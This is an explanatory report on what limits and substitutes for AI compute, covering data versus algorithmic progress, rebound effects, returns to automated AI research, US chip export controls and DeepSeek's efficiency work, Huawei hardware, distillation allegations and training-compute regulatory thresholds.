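Beren Millidge argues that most apparent algorithmic progress comes from better training data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), he compares Alibaba's Qwen3 with Meta's older Llama 2. Their designs are nearly the same, but Qwen3 is far more capable, which he attributes to a larger dataset full of generated mathematics, code and questions like those used to test models. He admits he has little detailed evidence and proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on both old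 and new data with the same compute.

Patel and Han did this a year later, with model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, newer data gave a 12-fold gain and newer designs a 3.7-fold gain. This supports Millidge well at small scale, though the test was mostly easy multiple-choice questions in English. It may have understated the value of datasets with broader content, such as the Pile, which includes code and patents. The Pile did worse than an older collection of web pages.

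The two gains also overlap. Multiplying them gives a 44-fold gain, but Patel and Han's combined rate of 1.57-fold a year comes to only about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design mattered little, because much of it made training stable enough to use more compute. Small models may also benefit more from careful selection of training text, since they have less room for useless text.

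If better data explains most of the gain, a developer can't count on algorithms to make up for a shortage of good text. Most of the datasets in the experiment were selected from the same web archive, and at some point more careful selection will add little. Patel and Han didn't test generated text, which could extend the supply.

### When savings increase total use

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power cheap enough for many new purposes. This is called the rebound effect. For AI, the effect depends on the elasticity of demand (ε), which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%.

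Suppose algorithms become A times as efficient and the price falls in proportion. Use then grows by A^ε, and each unit takes 1/A as much compute, so total compute changes by a factor of

A^(ε−1)

With a fourfold gain, total compute halves if ε is 0.5, stays the same if it is 1 and doubles if it is 1.5. Energy use changes by the same factor if the energy per computation stays constant. When compute makes up only part of the price, the price falls less. If its share is half, ε has to be above 2 for total compute to rise.

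*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites estimates that, for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions, better algorithms cut the price about 3.2-fold a year and cheaper hardware cut it about 1.3-fold, for a combined cut of about 4.2-fold. If AI companies' revenue tripled in a year while prices fell that much, customers bought about 12.6 times as much AI output of constant quality. If the price cut caused all of this growth, the price elasticity of demand, ε, would be about 1.8.

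That estimate of ε is probably too high, because demand also grew as models improved and more people learned to use them. If these changes alone would have tripled demand at unchanged prices, ε is 1. If they would have more than tripled it, ε is below 1. The price series also covers open models, while most of the revenue comes from closed ones. Nobody has a reliable estimate of ε for AI.

Total use has outgrown the savings, whatever the cause. Google said in May 2025 that it was processing 480 trillion tokens a month, up from 9.7 trillion a year earlier. It later reported that the energy used by a typical text prompt to its Gemini chatbot had fallen 33-fold in 12 months, but that its data centers had used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year in 2026.

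Some of the growth comes from models using more tokens for each answer. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in training compute. But these models need much more inference compute, so the price of an answer can rise even as the price of a token falls.

The energy efficiency of chips has improved more slowly than AI computing capacity has grown. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth in the world's AI computing capacity of about 3.3-fold a year. Nvidia's B200 does roughly 1.6 times as much 16-bit arithmetic per watt as the H100, which came out about two years earlier. At those rates, the power needed to run the chips grows about 2.6-fold a year.

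When a site already uses all the power its grid connection can supply, better algorithms can't raise its electricity use, however much they increase demand for computing. They let the developer serve more customers or run more experiments with the same power. This makes each megawatt more valuable, so the developer has a stronger reason to pay for additional power.

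## Compute and automated research in place of scarce ideas

Better algorithms save chips, memory and power, but someone has to discover them first. A developer short of research ideas can hire more researchers, though each one tends to find less as the easy discoveries run out. It can instead use more compute, by letting finished models reason for longer, doing more reinforcement learning on a smaller model, or running AI agents that do part of the research.

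### Why ideas get harder to find

The economist Charles Jones proposed the usual equation for this problem in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

ΔA = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here, A is algorithmic efficiency, ΔA is its improvement over a short period, R is research effort, and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same team improves algorithms by the same percentage every year. If β and λ are both 1, that percentage halves each time algorithms become twice as efficient, so a developer has to double its research effort to keep improving them at the same rate.

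In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips every two years had come to take more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress takes ever more research in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

Progress can be fast even when ideas get harder to find. Over those four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of density. This ratio, λ/β in the equation, is the return to research. For AI, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* collects central estimates of 0.83 for computer chess, about 1.2 for image recognition and 1.89 for language models. Some past gains can't be repeated, such as those from removing duplicate pages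 from training text or correcting the balance between model size and data.

If AI systems do the research themselves, doubling algorithmic efficiency could let the same chips do twice as much research. If the return is above 1, that research would more than double efficiency again, and progress would speed up. If the return is below 1, each round of research would improve efficiency less than the one before.

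### Longer reasoning in place of training

A trained model can often make up for weaker training by working longer on each answer. For example, it can write many answers and keep one that passes a check. A model that solves a programming problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts and a 99% chance in 500. Without a reliable check, the extra attempts help much less, because nobody knows which answer is right.

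*Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023) estimated how much extra compute per answer would replace a given amount of training.

| Task | Extra compute per answer | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times | 10 times |
| Tasks that divide into steps | 100 to 1,000 times | 100 times |
| Tasks with cheap, reliable checks | 100,000 to 1 million times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

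They had seen the exchange in the last row only in programming and formal mathematics. Tasks that depend on specific facts may not benefit at all, since a model can't reason its way to a fact it never learned.

Training a model with less compute and using more for each answer raises total compute use if the model has many users. Training Chinchilla took 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, so cutting that to a tenth would save 5.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If each answer then took 10 times as much compute, the saving would be used up after answers that would have taken the original Chinchilla 420 billion tokens, or 38 billion if each took 100 times as much. OpenAI's models reportedly generated about 130 billion tokens a day in 2024, so at that volume the saving would last between seven hours and three days. A developer's own research team needs far fewer answers, and Villalobos and Atkinson predicted that companies might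 use these stronger but more compute-intensive versions of their models to speed up AI research.

Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* builds on these estimates to find the best split between training and inference. If making up for a 1% cut in training compute takes k% more compute per answer, total compute is lowest when training uses k times as much as all the answers together. At k = 1.5, a developer should use 60% of its compute for training and 40% for answers.

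In 2023 Villalobos and Atkinson had too little data to quantify the effect of chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Chain of thought became the most important method when reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) roughly estimates that the training methods behind these models cut the pre-training (the initial training on text) needed for a given performance about tenfold. The estimate rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark. It also combines the effect of longer answers with that of the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason.

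Extra compute helps less when a model is already good at a task. In *GPT‑5.6* (2026), OpenAI reports that having four agents work on a problem together raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, its main model at the time, from 90.4% to 92.2% on a test of web research and from 71.2% to 74.3% on a security test. The extra agents also save time, which may matter more than a few points to a developer in a hurry.

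### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, shows how reinforcement learning can replace some of the initial training. Each earlier version of GPT had used much more training compute than the one before. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, yet GPT-5 did better on many useful tasks, including programming and search.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4.5 took 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and 90 to 165 days. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $170 million to $790 million. Before reasoning models, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, the later stages that include reinforcement learning. In an illustrative example from Epoch AI, $2 million of the post-training used for reasoning models could make a model with $20 million of pre-training match one with $200 million.

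OpenAI could presumably have built a better model by applying the new methods to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks time was the main reason it didn't. Larger models take longer to run in RL environments, and the methods still needed many experiments and new training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were better than OpenAI's at programming. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. This is an outside reading of OpenAI's motives, but it fits the break-even condition, since a close rival makes the faster option more valuable.

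OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimates, even though the final training run was smaller and cheaper. Working out how to do that run took more experiments.

This substitute also has a limit. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pre-training compute would catch up in eight months and then be as expensive to expand as pre-training. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a year later, but checking the forecast would require a reliable figure for its training compute.

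### Agents in place of researchers

AI agents can write code, run experiments and analyze the results, and they are cheap compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol has a list price of $30 per million tokens written, so an agent using it to write 50 tokens a second nonstop costs about $47,000 a year. The text it reads and the experiments it runs cost extra.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it started at 1% or less. The number of tokens used by its internal agents grew about 22-fold over the same period. These figures show that agents now compete with experiments for the same chips, but OpenAI cautions that they show adoption and do not measure research progress.

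OpenAI also tests its models on research tasks such as debugging and speeding up training. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on OpenAI's index of these tasks, compared with 41.7% for the previous model. However, the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra beat Sol on two of the four tests that OpenAI scores separately, so a higher score may not mean a model is more useful to researchers.

Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 R&D tasks from its internal records and sorted them into 378 categories. Its model Claude then investigated how the company did each kind of work, and a separate copy of Claude rated how far AI had taken over that work. Anthropic weighted the categories by the staff time each takes.

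In Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with Claude, but it was not fully autonomous in any area.

These ratings could be too high, because a model may overrate other copies of itself. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. The index could also understate Claude's share of the work, because a task that Claude has largely taken over needs less staff time and therefore carries less weight.

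Even if the 26% figure were accurate, the gain in speed would be modest. If the tasks that Claude leads took no time and everything else took as long as before, the total time would fall by 26%, so research would go 1.35 times as fast. For a fourfold speedup, the other 74% would also have to go about three times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the slowest remaining step limits the overall speed. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that this step at Anthropic is now human review of code.

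Independent studies give a mixed picture of how well AI does research, and Cunningham and colleagues summarize two of them. Si and colleagues (2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research rate highly compared with those of human researchers. Ideas that look promising can still fail when tested, however. In *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) drew on four attempts at autonomous research, too few to estimate a failure rate, and found weaknesses both in judging what is worth pursuing and in carrying out the work.

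AI agents look better in the companies' own tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. They also report that recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimization problem, but often fail at complex debugging. Agents can most easily replace researchers on optimization problems because these have a clear score. The gains may not last, because once agents have found the easy improvements to one part of a system, the other parts limit its performance.

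### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI's help with research would become self-sustaining, meaning that AI capabilities would keep improving faster and faster even with a fixed number of human researchers and chips. Their condition is

return to research × research gain per capability point × capability gain from efficiency > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research 1. They set the capability gain from efficiency at 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points (6.5 times the natural logarithm of 2). The condition then holds if each point raises research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

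In other words, a doubling of efficiency must lead to a doubling of research. At 15% per point, 4.5 additional points do exactly that.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that AI gave researchers no clear benefit at the time of the first model and made them four times as productive by the time of the second. That is about 9% per point, so a 4.5-point gain makes researchers a little under 50% more productive. At that rate, the feedback speeds up progress but would die out without more people or chips. To reach the threshold, AI would have had to make researchers about 12 times as productive over those 16 points.

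Neither number is solid. The fourfold gain comes from Anthropic staff's own estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one used to count the 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Respondents to a survey by METR, a group that tests AI systems, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Gain per point needed | Estimated gain per point | Self-sustaining? |
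|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' values | 15% | 9% | No |
| Researchers are only twice as productive | 15% | 4% | No |
| Labor is a third of research, and compute the rest | 15% | 3% | No |
| Half the capability gain requires larger training runs | 31% | 9% | No |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% | Yes |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% | Yes |

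The rate of algorithmic progress matters because faster progress from the same research effort means a higher return on that effort. The conclusion changes at a rate of about sevenfold a year, which is well within the range of published estimates.

The last row matters most for judging current models. An average since early 2025 is a poor guide to the latest models if the benefits arrived late, and Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point is rising. Their result therefore doesn't rule out that the newest models have already reached the threshold. The row on labor gives a reason to doubt that they have. Staff surveys measure how much faster people do their own tasks, but research also needs experiments, which agents can't speed up simply by writing code faster.

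The calculation also leaves out money. More capable models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so the full feedback is stronger than the research loop alone. The feedback through revenue is slower, because chips and power plants take years to build.

### Two conditions that must both hold

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, separates two kinds of progress that the 15% calculation combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does per unit of inference compute. In the paper's model, when chips and staff are fixed, progress accelerates only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

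Efficiency alone fails because people become the bottleneck. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, unlimited AI labor multiplies research by at most

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. As a rough illustration, if α is Anthropic's 26%, the limit is 1.35 when σ = 0, the same as under Amdahl's law, and about 2.2 when σ is 0.61, the paper's value. With the same σ of 0.61, the limit rises to about 6 at 50% automation and to more than 350 at 90%.

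Greater capability alone also fails, because if AI can do more tasks but each chip does no more work, the developer has to spread the same amount of AI labor across more tasks.

The paper estimates a return for each kind of progress, and both returns must exceed 1. It measures capability by METR's time horizon, the human working time needed for tasks that a model completes half the time. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and the paper attributes 46% of the growth to better software. It then estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a return of 3.45, well above 1, although the estimate of task lengths relies on only 15 tasks longer than four hours. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clear goal, which makes them tidier than real research.

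The return for efficiency is only 1.07, because the paper assumes that efficiency improves about 2.5-fold a year while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The 2.5-fold figure is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. Half the weight is on an estimate of how fast the compute needed to answer graduate-level science questions is falling, inferred from the prices of open models. That estimate alone would give a return of 1.36. The lowest estimate includes only improvements that don't depend on larger training runs, and alone would give a return of about 0.1.

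Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 repeats of the calculation, each using values drawn from the plausible ranges. According to the paper, this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, and weighting the four estimates differently would change it. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of cases, which is a more robust result. No case in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress met both conditions, compared with 85% in the fastest fifth. A developer hoping for self-sustaining progress should therefore care at least as much about making its research agents cheaper to run as about extending what they can do.

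Neither model settles whether AI could become much better than people at choosing research directions. The October model counts better judgment only as higher efficiency on a task, so it may leave out the largest possible gain from AI research. If it also counted experimental compute as research effort, inputs would grow about 3.2-fold a year and the efficiency return would fall to 0.8. A developer that replaces researchers with agents may then have too few chips to test all its ideas.

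## Chip export controls and other limits set by governments

A government can create a shortage that money doesn't quickly fix. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Chinese developers have tried nearly every available substitute. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes DeepSeek's chief executive saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

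### What was restricted and what reached China

The October 2022 rule covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia then made the H800 for Chinese customers, which was nearly as fast as an H100 but had slower connections. A second rule, in October 2023, banned exports of the H800 to China.

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which computes as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that followed in January, including a 25% tariff on eligible chips and a limit on shipments to China of half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use.

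US export licenses alone did not get many Nvidia H200 chips into mainland China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, found in July that more Chinese companies had licenses but hardly any had chips. The first deliveries came in August, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, but most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside the mainland. By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants companies to rely less on American technology, had not approved large imports. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

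Nvidia then stopped shipping these chips to China and gave no reason. It had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the previous quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

So by late 2026 both governments were causing the shortage, which pushed up prices. Sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Some of that increase may reflect the worldwide rise in memory prices.

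### Designing around slower chips

DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) explains how the company designed the model around the chip's main weakness, which was that chips within a server could exchange only 400 gigabytes per second, down from 900. That is a serious handicap for a mixture-of-experts model, which constantly sends tokens to experts on other chips. DeepSeek therefore spread the experts over eight servers but let each token use experts on at most four of them. It also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication, so that data could move while the other units computed.

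According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training V3 took 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens. With 2,048 chips, that is 3.7 days per trillion, or 54 days for the full training set of 14.8 trillion tokens. The full training took 2.788 million GPU hours. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million GPU hours on better chips without outperforming V3.

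Most of that elevenfold difference comes from the model's design. Zhao and colleagues count 250 billion FLOP per training token for V3 and 2,448 billion for the Llama model. V3 needs fewer because it uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek's engineers apparently got about as much useful work from an hour on a restricted chip as Meta did from an hour on an unrestricted one, with help from 8-bit arithmetic.

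Some people doubted DeepSeek's figures. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) checked them against standard scaling formulas, which predict about 2.5 million GPU hours for V3, and concluded that the model follows the usual scaling laws. The widely quoted cost of $5.6 million covers GPU rental for the final training run but excludes earlier experiments and salaries.

DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that at a context of a million tokens, the larger version, V4-Pro, needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the attention memory that V3.2 needed. It also describes software that splits the experts into small groups, so that one group computes while the next receives its data. This made inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as strong alternatives, and DeepSeek tested it on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. With this method, each gigabyte per second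 of connection speed supports 6.1 trillion FLOP per second, and faster connections add little beyond that. This reduced DeepSeek's need for connection speed, which the 2022 rule restricted.

Even with these savings, DeepSeek's training compute grew more slowly than the leaders'. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. By the 6 × N × D rule, that takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times V3's total. Compute for the largest models reportedly grows fivefold a year, which would be a more than eightfold increase over the 16 months between the two models.

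### Huawei's chips and Chinese electricity

Huawei's Ascend series is the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. DeepSeek used Huawei chips for part of the training of V4-Flash, its smaller V4 model, according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, which cites Reuters. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia chips.

A single Ascend chip is much slower than Nvidia's best, so Huawei connects more of them. Its CloudMatrix384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips across 16 racks, four of which hold only networking equipment. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that connections between servers are less than 3% slower than those within a server, so that a large model can treat the whole system almost as one machine. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) puts its speed at hundreds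 of petaFLOP per second (a petaFLOP is 10¹⁵ operations). The research firm SemiAnalysis published a more exact comparison with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 in April 2025:

| | Huawei CloudMatrix384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 384 | 72 |
| Speed at 16 bits, petaFLOP per second | 300 | 180 |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW |
| Power per petaFLOP per second | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW |

Huawei's CloudMatrix384 does 1.7 times the work of Nvidia's system with 3.9 times the power, but the extra electricity is cheap. Matching one Nvidia system takes 60% of a CloudMatrix384, and that share draws about 335 kW, 190 kW more than Nvidia's system. At Rabobank's American grid price, the extra power costs roughly $150,000 a year. That is only about 5% of the annual cost of renting H100s with the same computing power, which would be about $3.2 million at $2 an hour per chip.

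That makes the trade-off attractive in a country that can build power plants quickly, but extra electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. Matching a one-gigawatt site full of Nvidia systems would take about 2.3 GW and 1.6 million Huawei Ascend 910C chips. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of these chips in 2026. The H200s held in Hong Kong could do more computing than that entire planned output.

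Chip production is therefore the limiting factor, and a separate set of American controls restricts it. ARY News' *China's DeepSeek to make permanent 75% price cut* notes that the ban on Nvidia's best chips has helped Huawei's sales, while curbs on chipmaking equipment have limited how many Ascend chips it can make. The two policies partly work against each other, because the ban guarantees a market for the Chinese chip industry that the equipment curbs are meant to hold back.

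DeepSeek's prices reflected the chip shortage, at least at first. The company said V4-Pro cost up to 12 times as much as V4-Flash because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to the Reuters reporter Baptista. V4-Pro's price of $3.48 per million output tokens was still far below OpenAI's $30 and Anthropic's $25 (Fortune, 2026). DeepSeek expected to lower the price once Huawei delivered its newer Ascend 950 systems in large numbers in the second half of the year. But it made a 75% cut permanent about a month after the launch, well before those deliveries were due, so competition for customers probably mattered too.

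### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also use Nvidia chips without importing them. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centers there rented computing power to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, had earlier advised that providing computing power as a service was not an export. The law firm WilmerHale, in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), calls the agency's new position a significant policy shift.

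The new rule requires suppliers to get a license before sending advanced chips to a foreign data center if they know it provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than a set amount of computing power. BIS (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the chip restrictions. The rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It can also apply to chips already installed if their owner starts renting them to Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

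The threshold works out to 758 H100s or H200s. Running at 30% of their top speed, that many chips could repeat V3's training in about five and a half months and V4-Pro's in about 16 months. The rule counts digitally linked data centers together, even if a company rents just under the limit from each of several providers and splits the training among them. It does not cover data centers in the United States.

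Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Investors seem to think the rented capacity was large. The bank Jefferies estimated that the rule could cut Nvidia's data center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia replied that it had enough other waiting customers to make up for any loss.

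Banned chips also reach Chinese developers. The Indian Express describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published parameters of leading Chinese models, suggesting that their developers had trained them on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States never allowed into China. The patterns can at most identify the type of chip, not whether somebody smuggled it into China or rented it out in Malaysia.

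### Learning from rivals' models

Distillation replaces some of a developer's own training compute with a rival's. It takes few chips but usually breaks the rival's terms of service.

OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this. Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek.

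If each answer averaged 2,000 tokens, 16 million exchanges would come to 32 billion tokens. At $25 per million tokens, that would cost $800,000, far less than developers pay for handmade training tasks. Those tokens would equal only 0.1% of V4-Pro's training text, so they could not replace the initial training. They could matter a good deal in later stages, where developers train on far fewer but better examples. DeepSeek's alleged share would be about 300 million tokens, which seems too little to explain much of its models' ability.

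DeepSeek responded to the earlier accusation in 2025, when *Nature* reviewed its paper on the reasoning model R1. The company told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train the underlying model might include text written by other models. This response came before Anthropic's claims and does not address them.

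Outsiders can't check either side's account, because only Anthropic has its usage records and only the Chinese developers know what they trained on. A developer may send a rival's model thousands of questions just to compare scores. *DeepSeek-V4* compares DeepSeek's model with several versions of Claude on the company's own coding tasks and states that it included outside models only for evaluation. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter and supports strict export controls.

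Developers can distill their own models as well as those of rivals. DeepSeek trained separate V4 specialists for mathematics, coding and other fields, then distilled them into a single model. This did not reduce the resources needed to train the specialists. Because distillation can be internal, the word "distillation" in a Chinese technical report is not evidence that the developer copied a rival's model.

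### Did scarcity cause the efficiency gains?

The controls may explain some of DeepSeek's efficiency, since expensive inputs encourage companies to find ways to use less of them. The case is strongest for DeepSeek's work on coping with slow connections, which Zhao and colleagues describe as a response to the H800. Engineers with unrestricted chips would have had much less reason to do that work or to make V4 run well on Huawei's chips.

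The case that export controls caused the larger savings is weak. Most of DeepSeek V3's advantage over Llama 3.1 came from using only a small share of its parameters for each token, and developers with free access to Nvidia's chips have made the same choice. V3 uses 5.5% of its parameters per token and DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses 3.1%, while Trinity Large, an American model, uses 3.3%. Meta, one of the largest buyers of GPUs, switched to this design for Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 4%. Google also made large energy savings on Gemini without any export controls on its chips.

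DeepSeek also looks unusually efficient when compared with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta deliberately kept to a simple dense design. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with the industry's existing trend of falling costs. American developers also have reasons to save compute. According to Fortune, OpenAI and Anthropic raised prices and limited use to cope with demand.

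DeepSeek treats efficiency as only a partial substitute for chips. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's narrower world knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" than its closed rivals had, and the company planned to use more compute next time. V3.2 also needed more tokens than Gemini 3.0 Pro to produce answers of the same quality, which offsets part of its savings per token. V4, trained with three times as much compute as V3, narrowed the knowledge gap but still trailed Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

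On this evidence, the export controls probably affected which problems DeepSeek's engineers worked on more than how fast they progressed. It is hard to be more certain because there is no similar Chinese developer with unlimited chips to compare DeepSeek with.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were about 4 months behind the best models overall. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, estimated that two Chinese models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks. DeepSeek estimated that its V4-Pro model was 3 to 6 months behind on reasoning tests.

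The lag is small compared with the difference in compute. By Epoch AI's estimates of chips and training time, GPT-4.5 took very roughly 10 to 40 times as much training compute as V4-Pro, although OpenAI released it more than a year earlier. If the leaders' effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a lag of four months corresponds to a 2.5-fold gap in effective compute, and a lag of seven months to about a fivefold gap. Chinese developers evidently make up much of the remaining difference through means such as better data, published methods, reinforcement learning and perhaps distillation.

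But neither Epoch AI's figure nor the institute's measures how much the controls have slowed China down, because nobody knows what the lag would have been without them. Chinese developers have also trained on H800s bought before the ban, on rented chips and reportedly on smuggled ones, so the lag reflects controls that left them considerable access to advanced chips. The effect of the November 2026 rule will not appear until developers release models they trained after it. Part of the lag would exist even without controls, since followers need time to copy a leader's methods. An open-weight model's lag also depends partly on when closed developers release their own models, which they may have been using internally for months.

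Test scores also don't measure what may be the worst effects of a chip shortage. A developer can concentrate its chips on one good model and still have too few to serve customers or run experiments. DeepSeek, for example, had limited capacity for V4-Pro at launch. Controls could therefore greatly reduce the economic benefit China gets from AI while barely delaying the date on which its best model reaches a given score.

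### Why training-compute thresholds leak

Governments also use training compute to decide which models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. These rules are simple because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but they rely on it being a good guide to capability.

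V4-Pro, one of the strongest open models in the world, took an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, 3% below the European threshold. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and some of the attention computation, which could easily push the true total over the threshold. V3 was at about a third of the threshold.

Better algorithms make a fixed threshold less effective each year. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor g each year, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take

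C₀ / g^t

after t years. At a threefold gain, what takes 10²⁶ FLOP now will take 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. At Scher's median of 16-fold for developers catching up, it will take 4 × 10²³, less than Chinchilla's training compute. The limit on rented chips weakens in the same way. With a threefold yearly gain, 758 chips will do the work of about 6,800 two years later.

Developers can also rely on compute that the threshold doesn't cover. Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that using more compute per answer could make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP perform like one trained with 10²⁶ on most language tasks, without adding to its training total. A distilled model also benefits from compute that another developer used. Sara Hooker, then head of research at the AI company Cohere, argued more broadly in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between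 compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

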